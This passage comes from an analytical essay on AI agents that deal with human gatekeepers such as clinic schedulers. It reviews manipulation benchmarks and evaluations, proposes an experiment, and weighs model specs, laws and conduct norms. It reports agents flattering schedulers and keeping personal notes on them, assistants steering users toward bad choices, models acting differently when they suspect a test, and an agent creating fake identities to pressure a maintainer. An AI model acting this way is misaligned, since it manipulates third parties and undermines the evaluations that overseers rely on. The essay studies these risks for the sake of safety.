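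The agent in version (c) of the clinic example, which charms the scheduler and keeps notes on her, would probably do well on all three scales, which Zhou and colleagues intended as measures of social skill. The scheduler likes the agent more after each call, which raises its relationship score. It loses nothing for secrecy as long as she never finds out about the notes. It might not lose anything on the social-rule scale either, because it was the scheduler who broke the clinic's rule. No scale covers the patients who had waited longer, because they are not in the conversation.

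Automatic scoring is also least reliable for social rules and secrets, the measures that matter most here. When GPT-4 judged characters played by models, its scores correlated with human judges' scores at 0.71 for achieving goals and 0.56 for relationships, but only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets. GPT-4 was often more lenient than people on both of these.

*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many such conversations and gives the characters a memory of the earlier ones. This setup would suit a study of how goodwill builds up, but the paper scored only goals and believability and dropped the relationship scale. Models with a simple memory got worse at achieving their goals over successive conversations, while people kept doing well.

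The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, by contrast, counts social influence as a form of power. In its 134 text-based games, an agent chooses from a list of actions. Each action is labelled by whether it gains power (through physical energy, money, social influence or control over others' well-being), makes other characters worse off, or breaks a moral rule, such as those against deception, spying and manipulation. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on ten of the games. An agent trained only to score points averaged 30, compared with 12 for an agent that chose at random. It also gained 67% more social influence and broke the rule against manipulation 67% more often. When the researchers steered the agent away from each of these, weighting the steering and the points equally, social influence and manipulation fell below the random agent's level, but the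 average score dropped to about 16.

This fits Christiano's worry that training a system to score well can also make it seek influence. But an agent that picks actions from a list can't write its own small talk. Comparing the agent with a random player also doesn't show whether it gained more influence than its task needed, which is the question in the clinic.

### What AI companies test before release

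Companies that test for social influence mostly look for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which 610 people considered a public issue. Some discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and the others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective.

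*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and added decisions about investments and health supplements. It measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). In one condition the model was told to use such tactics, and in another it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Yet the two conditions were often equally effective, and people tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. A count of manipulative remarks is therefore a poor guide to an agent's influence.

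The list of tactics is a bigger problem for measuring rapport. Its eight entries include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform, but not flattery or feigned fondness. An agent that told the scheduler "I'm always glad when it's you who answers" could therefore score zero. Participants were also deciding about their own opinions, money and health, whereas a gatekeeper decides about someone else's case. And because a chatbot differs from a flashcard in many ways, comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's manner.

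Other companies have used models as the targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which a version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy and the targets were simulated. In July, Anthropic had found that an earlier model, Opus 5, fell well short of being able to run such a campaign by itself. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok won 8% of the time, and xAI describes the game as particularly simple.

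*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade someone of something harmful, such as joining an extremist group. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. However, a model that refuses these requests may still flatter a receptionist to get a task done.

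Most of these tests were designed with a malicious user in mind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes the concern as people who could misuse models to change others' beliefs and behaviour. The user in the clinic example, however, only wanted to see a doctor sooner. Anthropic came somewhat closer to this case in simulations with models from six companies, where it looked for models steering a human coworker for their own reasons, among other behaviours. But it classed this as acting against the user's instructions, and an agent that charms a scheduler may be doing what its user hoped.

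Flattery does appear in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a small hackathon study. One language model played an assistant and another played a user facing one of eight decisions. Some assistants had instructions to lead the user to a worse choice. When a user was wondering whether to report misconduct at work, one such assistant praised his father's integrity, dwelt on how his employer might retaliate, then reassured him that staying quiet would protect his career and keep his dog fed. When the assistant could plan ahead, simulated users accepted the bad advice in 36% of conversations with an extra turn and 15% of those without one.

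Pi and colleagues used a model to classify whether each assistant was manipulating its user. It almost never flagged an honest assistant, but it missed 73% of the manipulative ones. Having the model score manipulation from 0 to 10 instead, with a cut-off of 2, reduced the misses to 20%. A developer could scan its agents' calls this way, but a cut-off that low might also flag agents that were just being nice, so a person would have to listen to the flagged calls.

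### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Asking schedulers how much they liked and trusted each caller would be the easiest way to study rapport, but *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt their answers. The researchers had two copies of the same language model talk to each other and tried 24 ways of building trust, including short friendly chats and instructions stating that the two had worked together for a long time. They then measured trust using an 18-question survey, games in which one model could invest money with the other, and how often a model changed its answer after reading a counter-argument.

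The models changed their answers to disputed factual questions more often, by about 16 to 18 percentage points, when a friendly chat came before the same counter-argument. This is direct evidence that rapport can make an argument more persuasive without improving it, at least among language models.

However, the three measures did not agree. The more an approach raised the models' stated trust in their partner, the less it tended to raise the amount they invested when $1,000 was at stake (a correlation of −0.54). Approaches that made models easier to persuade did not generally make them invest more either. These results may not apply to people, but social scientists also disagree about whether surveys and games measure the same kind of trust in humans. A scheduler might follow the rule despite rating a caller highly, or bend it for a caller she rated as average. Researchers should record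 her decision and use her ratings only to help explain it.

### An experiment with two callers

Suppose researchers hire people with scheduling experience to work several shifts at an invented clinic. The clinic has the same written rule as in the earlier example. The schedulers know that the patients are invented and that some callers will be AI agents.

An agent phones about each case in either a warm or a neutral manner. The warm agent jokes, sympathises and gives compliments. The neutral agent says please and thank you but otherwise gives only the facts. Both start by saying that they are AI and whom they are calling for. The neutral agent needs to be courteous because, if it were curt, the experiment would lack a neutral comparison, as Jensen's study of drug enforcement did.

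Two schedulers handle each case, one with each agent, and a computer assigns them at random. The rule puts the user first in some cases, puts another patient first in others, and leaves a tie in the rest. Before the calls begin, people who will not hear them write down which decisions the rule permits in each case. Otherwise the researchers might count a decision as leeway because they sympathised with it.

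A decision is favourable if the user gets the earlier appointment. The rapport effect is the percentage of decisions that are favourable with the warm agent minus the percentage with the neutral one. It is the sum of two differences between the agents, one in the percentage of decisions that are favourable and follow the rules, and the other in the percentage that are favourable but break the rules.

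### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each agent makes 200 calls.

| Decisions | Warm agent | Neutral agent | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All favourable | 96 (48%) | 72 (36%) | 12 points | 2 to 22 |
| Within the rules | 84 (42%) | 68 (34%) | 8 points | −1 to 17 |
| Rule departures | 12 (6%) | 4 (2%) | 4 points | 0.2 to 7.8 |

The interval expresses how far chance could have moved the result. For two percentages p and q, each from n calls, the margin on either side of the difference is

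1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ).

For all favourable decisions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/200 + 0.36 × 0.64/200), or about 0.096, so the effect is 12 ± 9.6 percentage points. For rule departures, the margin is 0.038, so the effect is 4 ± 3.8 percentage points.

Such a result would be good evidence that friendliness helps, but it would leave the size of the effect uncertain. An effect of 2 points would hardly matter to a clinic, while one of 22 points would mean that the agent's manner often determined who saw the doctor.

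Separating the extra appointments by whether they followed the rules is more useful for judging whether anyone should object. The warm agent got 24 more appointments than the neutral one. Sixteen were within the rules, and eight went to users when the rule put another patient first. A company that advertised the 12-point gain as a better success rate would be counting those eight as successes.

The evidence for the extra departures is also weaker than the interval suggests, because the formula is only approximate when counts are small, and there were only 16 departures. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if manner made no difference. The researchers could call the result suggestive. They would need about 730 calls per agent to reduce the margin of error to 2 points.

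These calculations also treat the 400 calls as independent, but they would not be, because every case comes up twice and each scheduler takes many calls. One scheduler who adored the warm agent might account for half of the departures. A proper analysis would adjust for these links between calls and report how much the schedulers differed.

### Separating competence from influence-seeking

Even a large rapport effect would not show that an agent is seeking influence, because an agent that forgets every call might produce the same effect just by being pleasant to talk to. The table lists five additions to the experiment, with the results that would suggest the agent is or isn't seeking influence.

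| What the researchers vary or check | Points to ordinary competence | Points to influence-seeking or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| One call or many | Earlier charm makes no difference to a later, neutral call | Earlier charm wins favours on a later, neutral call |
| Whether the scheduler will be useful again | The agent is equally friendly either way | The agent is friendlier if it will need her |
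| What the agent writes down | How the clinic works | Her family, moods and grievances |
| What it tells the user | It mentions the chat and any sign of queue-jumping | It leaves these out or denies them |
| What she decides on reflection | She stands by her decision | She reverses it |

To test the effect of repeated contact, the same agent could phone each scheduler once a week for five weeks, speaking warmly with some and neutrally with others. In the sixth week, it would call all of them in a neutral manner for a different patient. If the schedulers who got warm calls were then more generous, the cause would be standing goodwill, which outlasts the task that produced it. The agent would need to be equally accurate with both groups in the first five weeks, so that a better record of accuracy couldn't explain the difference.

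For the test of usefulness, the researchers could tell the agent either that the scheduler will handle its users' requests for the next year or that this is her last day. The task is the same either way, so the call needs the same warmth. Raters who don't know what the agent was told would score its friendliness from the transcript. A large gap between the two sets of scores would mean that the agent's friendliness depends on what the scheduler can do for it later. A small gap would not be alarming, because human secretaries are probably also nicer to people they expect to deal with again.

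In the notes test, each agent starts with an empty file and is told to save anything that might help. Raters then sort the notes into those about the clinic and those about the scheduler. On the next round of calls, half of the agents get all their notes back and half get only the notes about the clinic. If the first group books more appointments, the difference measures how much the notes about the scheduler help and gives the developer a reason to worry about them. If it doesn't, the developer can forbid those notes without losing appointments.

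After each call, the user asks the agent how it went and then why the scheduler agreed. The agent can't always know why, and leaving small talk out of a short summary is a minor fault. It would be much worse to say that the user was next in line when the scheduler had said otherwise. The researchers should check every answer against the transcript.

Debriefing comes closest to a test of manipulation. A day later, each scheduler rereads the patients' files for some of her decisions, without being reminded who called, and may change those decisions. The researchers then tell her how the agents differed and let her revise her decisions again. This roughly puts Tarsney's "semi-ideal" conditions into practice.

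The gatekeeper should review her decisions from both agents' calls, because people change some decisions whenever they review them. If she reverses many more of the decisions that favoured the warm agent, its charm probably led her to choices she doesn't endorse. Revisions she makes before learning about the agents' manner are better evidence, because afterwards she may change decisions just to look fair.

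### What could distort the results

A warm agent may also explain things better, which makes the effect of rapport hard to isolate. The negotiation competition had the same problem. A friendly agent will probably talk for longer, which gives it more chances to mention something useful. Language models are already wordy. In one set of SOTOPIA conversations, GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words per turn and people averaged 16.8.

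As a precaution, researchers can have both agents read out the facts in the same words, as Buyl and colleagues did with their counter-arguments. They can also ask the scheduler after each call to write down what is wrong with the patient. If she remembers more symptoms after warm calls, some of the rapport effect comes from better information, which the clinic should welcome. Researchers could also add a third agent that spends the extra minutes on something dull, such as reading the patient's details back, to test whether time on the phone has its own effect.

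The invented clinic is a harder problem, since schedulers who know that no patient will suffer may grant favours more freely, or may follow the rule more strictly because researchers are watching. Paying a bonus for correct decisions would restore some of the pressure of a real job. Because both agents face the same schedulers, the direction of the effect may well carry over to real clinics, but its size may not. The effect may also differ between countries. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States.

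Language models could play the schedulers for a tiny fraction of the cost. But they can respond to the agent differently than real people would, and the agent can also behave differently towards them. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Simulated schedulers are good enough for checking the instructions and for a first look at what an agent writes in its notes or whether it is friendlier to people it will need again, but a clinic can't use them to find out how often its own staff will bend the rule.

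Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. In xAI's audits of Grok 4.20's behaviour, the model said it might be in a test at a rate of 0.09, and xAI acknowledged that the model could have suspected this at other times without saying so. Human schedulers make the calls more realistic, but a clinic with no website and oddly tidy patient files might still reveal the experiment. Researchers can compare the calls in which an agent voiced suspicion with the rest, but this doesn't account for unspoken suspicion. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent normally behaves than bad behaviour is. If an agent keeps notes on a scheduler's children even when it suspects a test, there is little reason to expect it to stop in real use.

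### Testing on real people

Researchers could avoid the problems of an invented clinic by having agents phone real ones. Studies of discrimination, such as the one by Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, often work this way, and each of their emails took perhaps a few minutes of someone's time. But if a warm agent got an earlier appointment from a real clinic, a patient who had not agreed to take part would wait longer. The scheduler might also get into trouble for breaking a rule under influence that the researchers had designed.

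Experiments on real calls are easier to justify when nobody loses out. A restaurant chain could let a company vary how friendly its agent is when it calls to book tables on quiet nights, provided the staff knew about the study. That would show whether friendliness gets better service when there are plenty of free tables, but not whether it does when callers outnumber tables.

Even with invented patients, it is hard to get informed consent from the schedulers without spoiling the experiment, because schedulers who know that researchers are studying charm will be on guard against it. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the callers will differ, that the researchers are withholding some details until the end, and that they can then withdraw their data.

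Akbulut and colleagues went further and misled their participants into thinking they could give up part of a promised bonus to support a non-profit that did not exist. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the study. Afterwards, every participant got an explanation by video and in writing, then had to pass a quiz on it. The quiz is worth copying because people click through explanations, and a scheduler who did so might leave the study believing she had made a friend.

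The test of personal notes needs extra care because schedulers may mention their real families. Researchers could warn them beforehand that callers may store what they say, show them the notes at the end, and delete the notes once the raters have sorted them. This seems better than giving each scheduler an invented life to talk about, since few people warm to a caller who asks about a fictional relative. The warning will make some schedulers more guarded, so the experiment may understate what an agent could learn about people who weren't warned.

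Researchers also need to contain the agents. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. An agent with a phone line that is told to get an appointment might call a real clinic when the fictional one refuses, or look up the scheduler and message her at home. Its calls and emails should reach only the people in the study, and a researcher should be able to cut off any conversation. But an agent that calls another number and finds the line dead has one more clue that it is in a test.

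## Norms for agents that deal with gatekeepers

A developer that ran such an experiment and found its agent moving patients up a waiting list by charming gatekeepers would have to decide what to forbid. Two AI companies have published documents about how their models should treat people, and several laws limit deception by machines. Lawyers, lobbyists and government suppliers have also worked for decades under rules about approaching people who have discretion over decisions. Most of these rules concern lies, money or secrecy, so they offer little guidance on sincere compliments.

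### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes Claude's "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone else Claude deals with. If a patient has Claude phone a clinic, the patient is a principal and the scheduler isn't.

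Claude should still care about the scheduler's wellbeing. Askell and colleagues give the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Claude may therefore make the strongest honest case for its own patient and need not argue for anyone else on the list.

Claude's standard of honesty is higher than most people's, and it should not tell even white lies, such as saying that it loves a gift it dislikes. This rules out claiming to have spent forty minutes on hold when it hasn't, or telling the scheduler, as in version (b) of the clinic example, that she was the first helpful person it had spoken to all day, unless she was. Claude may not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, even if the company using it wants it to. A scheduler who never thinks to ask has less protection, though the general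 ban on creating false impressions should cover some of those cases.

Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions only in ways that are accurate and relevant, and relevance is harder for a charming agent to achieve. A clinic scheduler may explain the waiting list well, but that has no bearing on who needs a doctor. Claude could thank her for the explanation but should not use the compliment to get an appointment. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. It seems right to treat this as a warning sign rather than a complete test, since some flattery works even when it is disclosed.

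For harm to people outside the conversation, the constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Version (b) is a hard case because two further distinctions support opposite conclusions. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody told it to do, and the user in (b) asked for an earlier appointment but didn't ask the agent to flatter anyone. But Anthropic also considers causing harm directly worse than contributing to harm that someone else freely chooses to do, and the scheduler passed over the other two patients.

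In its safety rules, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. This doesn't seem to forbid the notes in version (c) if the developer authorised them by switching on the memory feature. The rule is meant for an AI that gains power against its developer's wishes, whereas in (c) the developer may be quite happy with the result.

Anthropic says that Claude might not always live up to the document. In an exercise with some safeguards off, Mythos 5 fell far short by creating fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

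### OpenAI's Model Spec, and what Google and Meta publish

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. That seems to cover both the scheduler and the other patients, but the model still has to work out which norms apply to a phone call with a clinic.

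In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI asked its models to consider third parties' likely preferences when interpreting instructions, and to favour actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users (OpenAI, 2025). The second request was part of a rule about controlling side effects, which users could not override. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has now made this rule a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but passes on an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. In principle, though, letting users waive the rule is odd, because someone else may bear the side effects.

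The 2025 version also barred models from accumulating data, credentials or other resources as an end in itself, but allowed it as a means of following instructions. The notes in (c) would probably qualify for that exception, since they help the agent get appointments. That version also required agents to have explicit authorisation for high-risk activities, including deception and acquiring resources. Mowshowitz says the new version does not change OpenAI's separate commitment not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation. That commitment might cover an agent that flatters every receptionist in a city, but OpenAI lists such manipulation beside threats such as mass surveillance and probably meant more sinister uses.

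A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memory and context. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should not reveal that she is pregnant, which she had mentioned in another conversation. This is a sensible rule for users, and a similar one could help gatekeepers who confide in an agent, such as the scheduler who mentions her daughter's exams. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

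Google and Meta offer the consumer agents that phone businesses, but neither appears to have published a comparable account of how its models should treat third parties. Google's generative AI use policy forbids passing off AI output as human work to deceive. That rule restricts users' conduct and gives little guidance on how the model should behave on a call that Google designed.

### What the law covers

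The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits selling or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

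The law covers harm to "another person", so it could protect a patient who loses an appointment because an agent manipulated the scheduler. But a compliment probably doesn't appreciably impair the scheduler's ability to decide, and waiting a few more days is significant harm only for some illnesses. The ban would apply more clearly to an agent that invented an emergency and so delayed treatment for someone who was seriously ill.

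Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as their voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with employers monitoring their staff. It is unclear whether the ban covers an outside caller whose agent listens for signs that a scheduler is tired, but a developer would be unwise to build that feature for Europe.

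Article 50 requires developers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It protects anyone who talks to the system, including a receptionist at work. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed others, mainly for high-risk systems.

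California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people online about whether it is a bot in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. "Online" means on a website or app, so the law doesn't cover phone calls. Even by email, an agent asking for an earlier appointment isn't obviously trying to sell anything. Utah requires businesses to disclose that their chatbots are AI if a customer clearly asks. Both laws were written mainly for companies' bots, whereas an agent dealing with a gatekeeper works for the customer and may mislead someone who works for the business.

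The main US law on artificial voices, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, generally requires consent before anyone calls a mobile or home phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, though the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts need not follow the commission's reading of the Act. The consent requirement mostly doesn't apply to calls to a clinic's landline. It does apply to calls to a self-employed plumber's mobile, but the plumber has probably consented to calls about plumbing by advertising the number. The commission's rules also require artificial-voice messages to state at the start who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is artificial.

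European data protection law may matter more for version (c) than any of these AI rules. The notes about the scheduler are personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to know that the developer holds them, get a copy and object to their use. The regulation exempts a patient who keeps a private note about a friendly receptionist, but not a company that keeps such notes for all its users. However, the scheduler can't use these rights unless she knows which company to ask.

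| Law | Does it reach an agent phoning a clinic for a patient? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, but ordinary charm rarely meets the threshold for harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, the developer must make sure that the scheduler knows it is an AI |
| EU data protection law | Yes, if the developer keeps notes about the scheduler |
| California's bot law | No |
| US artificial-voice law | Mostly not on a landline, but consent is needed for a mobile |

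### What lawyers, suppliers and lobbyists may do

Legal thinking about AI agents often starts with their duties to the user. For example, *Loyal Agent Evals* tests whether agents act as fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests first, as trustees do. Its April 2026 run used 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. Loyalty matters, but an agent could be loyal to its user and still charm a medical scheduler into passing over other patients. Professions that represent clients have also had to work out what they owe to people other than the client.

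The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states adopt with changes, forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person (Rule 4.1). This protects people who rely on what a lawyer says, and the same principle applies easily to agents, which must not invent symptoms to persuade a scheduler. But the rule allows some bluffing. A lawyer who says that a client will never settle for less than $50,000 usually isn't making a statement of material fact, because other lawyers know not to take it literally. The rule also wouldn't cover a false compliment, which is immaterial to any legal claim. Schedulers have less experience with AI agents than lawyers have with one another, so agents need a stricter rule.

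Rule 3.5 forbids lawyers from talking privately with a judge about a pending case unless the law or the court allows it. The rule protects the other side's chance to hear and answer what the lawyer said. Every call to a clinic is private in this sense, because patients who have waited longer can't hear it or respond, but banning such calls would stop people from booking appointments by phone.

Two related rules are easier to adapt. The ABA's code for judges allows private contact about scheduling if the judge reasonably believes that nobody will gain an advantage and promptly tells the other parties. Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer who addresses a court without the other side present must tell the judge all the material facts, including unhelpful ones. An agent knows nothing about the other patients, but it knows whether its user's pain has eased since the referral. If it tells the scheduler what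 has got worse, it should also mention any improvement. Otherwise the scheduler is comparing a one-sided account of this patient with the ordinary records of the others.

US federal employees may generally accept an unsolicited gift worth up to $20 from someone with business before their agency, to a total of $50 a year from any one source, but never cash. These limits protect the public from officials who sell their decisions or appear to. Dollar limits work poorly for rapport, because a compliment has no market price. The rules also don't count soft drinks or coffee as gifts, although a soft drink doubled raffle-ticket sales in Regan's experiment. But the annual limit is a useful model because it adds up small favours from the same source. A clinic could likewise treat all calls from one company's agents as a single relationship, whichever patient each call concerns.

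Lobbying registers let the public see who is trying to influence officials. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbyists must name their clients and report each quarter on the issues they worked on and the bodies they contacted. Simple administrative requests, such as asking for a meeting or checking the status of a case, don't count as lobbying. Registering a patient's call about an appointment would be absurd, and publishing it would violate the patient's privacy. But a company whose agents make a million calls to clinics could publish totals, along with what its agents remember about the people who answer.

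Lobbying registers make lobbyists' relationships visible but don't make them less valuable. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator earned 24% less when that senator left office. Clients were apparently paying for the connection as well as the expertise. A developer whose agents had befriended every scheduler in a city would have similarly valuable connections, and disclosing them might even attract customers.

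### Six candidate norms

The table applies six possible norms to the three versions of the clinic call.

| Norm | (a) Facts | (b) Charm | (c) Charm and notes | Best placed to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is an AI and for whom it acts | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Developer, backed by law |
| Be courteous to everyone, whatever their usefulness | Meets it | Can't tell from one call | Probably breaks it | Developer |
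| Invent no feelings or history | Meets it | Breaks it if the compliment is untrue | Same as (b) | Developer |
| Ask only for what the gatekeeper may grant | Meets it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Gatekeeper's organisation |
| Keep no personal profiles or goodwill across users | Meets it | Meets it | Breaks it | Developer, backed by law |
| Tell the user how it got the result | Easy to meet | Depends on its report | Breaks it if it hides the notes | Developer and user |

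All three agents disclosed that they were AIs, so disclosure doesn't distinguish between the three versions. It is still worth requiring, because the scheduler needs it to judge how much to believe and how much to say about her own life. However, it may harm the people who most need an agent. A man who stammers may use an agent to make calls because receptionists hang up on him, and they may then hang up on the agent too. The fall in sales in Luo's experiment suggests that this could happen often. But hiding that the caller is an AI would take away the scheduler's choice. The clinic should solve the problem instead, by telling staff to take these calls. The agent could also explain, with the user's permission, that he finds the phone difficult.

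Under the norm of courtesy, an agent should treat a temp on her last day as well as it treats the head scheduler. The main argument against relying on this norm is that an agent could meet it by flattering them both. It works as a minimum standard that rules out turning cold when a gatekeeper says no. The blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh for closing a pull request was an extreme breach. The agent in (c) probably fails the standard because its notes exist to make it warmer towards someone it expects to need again. One scheduler can't see how an agent treats everyone else, so the developer would have to compare calls to check for unequal treatment.

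A ban on invented feelings and personal history would hold agents to a stricter rule than the people they compete with. A human secretary can say "I've had one of those mornings too" without anyone checking, and an agent that can't may sound stiff and do worse for its user. This disadvantage is probably small, because an agent can truthfully say plenty of pleasant things, such as "That's much clearer, thank you."

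A developer can check an agent's claims about its past calls against the call log, which shows, for example, whether another clinic kept it on hold for forty minutes, but nobody can check its claims about feelings this way. It seems best for agents on these calls not to claim feelings, beyond conventional phrases like "I'm sorry to bother you" that nobody takes as a report of an inner state. Under this norm, the compliment in (b) is acceptable only if the agent's other calls that day really were unhelpful.

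The fourth norm, asking only for what the gatekeeper may grant, is the only one that directly protects the two patients who had waited longer. But an agent usually doesn't know the written rule or how staff apply it, and some rules deserve to be bent, as the doctors in the veterans' hospitals thought. OpenAI (2025) also told its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and an agent that polices a clinic's waiting list might seem to be doing that.

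The agent can deal with most of this by asking, "Is anyone ahead of him who could take it?" This reminds the scheduler of people she might otherwise forget. The agent in (b) had no new facts to offer and never asked. If the scheduler says that two people are ahead but she'll squeeze him in anyway, the agent shouldn't press her or report her to her manager. It should say that its user doesn't want to take anyone's turn, unless the user has told it otherwise, in which case the user is responsible. If she explains that the clinic lets her use her judgement in close cases, the agent can accept, because she knows the rules better than it does.

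This would sometimes lose the user an appointment that a human assistant would have taken. Some users will consider that disloyal, but lawyers turn down advantages they could get only by improper means, and few people think this makes them bad at representing clients.

Unlike (b), (c) bans personal profiles and shared goodwill. The best argument against the ban is that callers who remember earlier conversations are less tiresome. The scheduler might even like the agent to ask how the exams went.

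An agent may keep most of the useful information from its calls, including how the clinic works and, when it books for a patient, what happened on earlier calls for that patient. Its developer may also publish how often its agents' facts turn out to be right. This builds a kind of goodwill, but gatekeepers can check the record, and the goodwill depends on the agents being accurate for everybody. The same exception covers open-source software, where an agent's record of good fixes is a fair reason to look at its next one. The agent should not keep notes on the scheduler's daughter's exams or the kind of joke that works with the scheduler. If the scheduler wants it to remember such things, she can say so, and the developer should then limit the notes to calls for the patient she was talking about.

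Finally, the agent should tell its user how it got the result. In (b), an honest report might read: "The clinic offered Thursday at ten. I had no new medical information to give. The scheduler and I got on well, and I didn't ask whether anyone was ahead of you." A user who reads that knows what kind of help the agent gave and can ring back to ask whether anyone was ahead.

Many users won't read the agent's report, and most of those who do will keep the appointment. The report could also hurt the scheduler, since it suggests in writing that she broke a rule, and a pleased user might post it online. The agent can reduce that risk by leaving out her name. Withholding the report would protect her very little when the user already has a transcript and a recording, as with Call for Me. The reports are also useful evidence for the developer. If an agent often reports that it had nothing new to say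 but got the appointment anyway, someone should listen to its calls.

### Who could enforce them

The developer can do the most, because it decides what the agent remembers and can search the agent's calls for false claims. But it also has a reason not to act, because users may switch to a rival whose agents still charm schedulers, even if all users would be better off if no company's agents did. There is little evidence so far that users would switch. In the negotiation experiments, warmth was associated with more deals but not with better terms, so an agent that stays polite but stops flattering may lose few appointments. A developer could test this by running the two-caller experiment on its own product.

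Users have less power than it might seem. They can tell an agent not to flatter anyone, and they can turn down an appointment they learn belonged to somebody else. But they benefit from the agent's tactics and rarely see the people who lose out.

The gatekeeper's organisation suffers when the fourth norm is broken and knows its own rules, so it is best placed to enforce that norm. A clinic could publish its rule for cancelled appointments where an agent can read it before calling, and have the scheduler record a reason whenever she departs from the order. It could also tell callers that staff will not discuss their private lives with AI agents, so the scheduler would not have to refuse each time. A large hospital group could take calls only from developers who agree to keep no notes on its staff. Developers would have to take such conditions seriously, because a calling product is worthless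 if nobody answers.

A family restaurant or the sole maintainer of a software library has no such bargaining power and can't audit a company's memory files. They depend on what developers choose to do and on what regulators can require of developers. This dependence is the best argument for putting at least the rules on disclosure and personal profiles into law.
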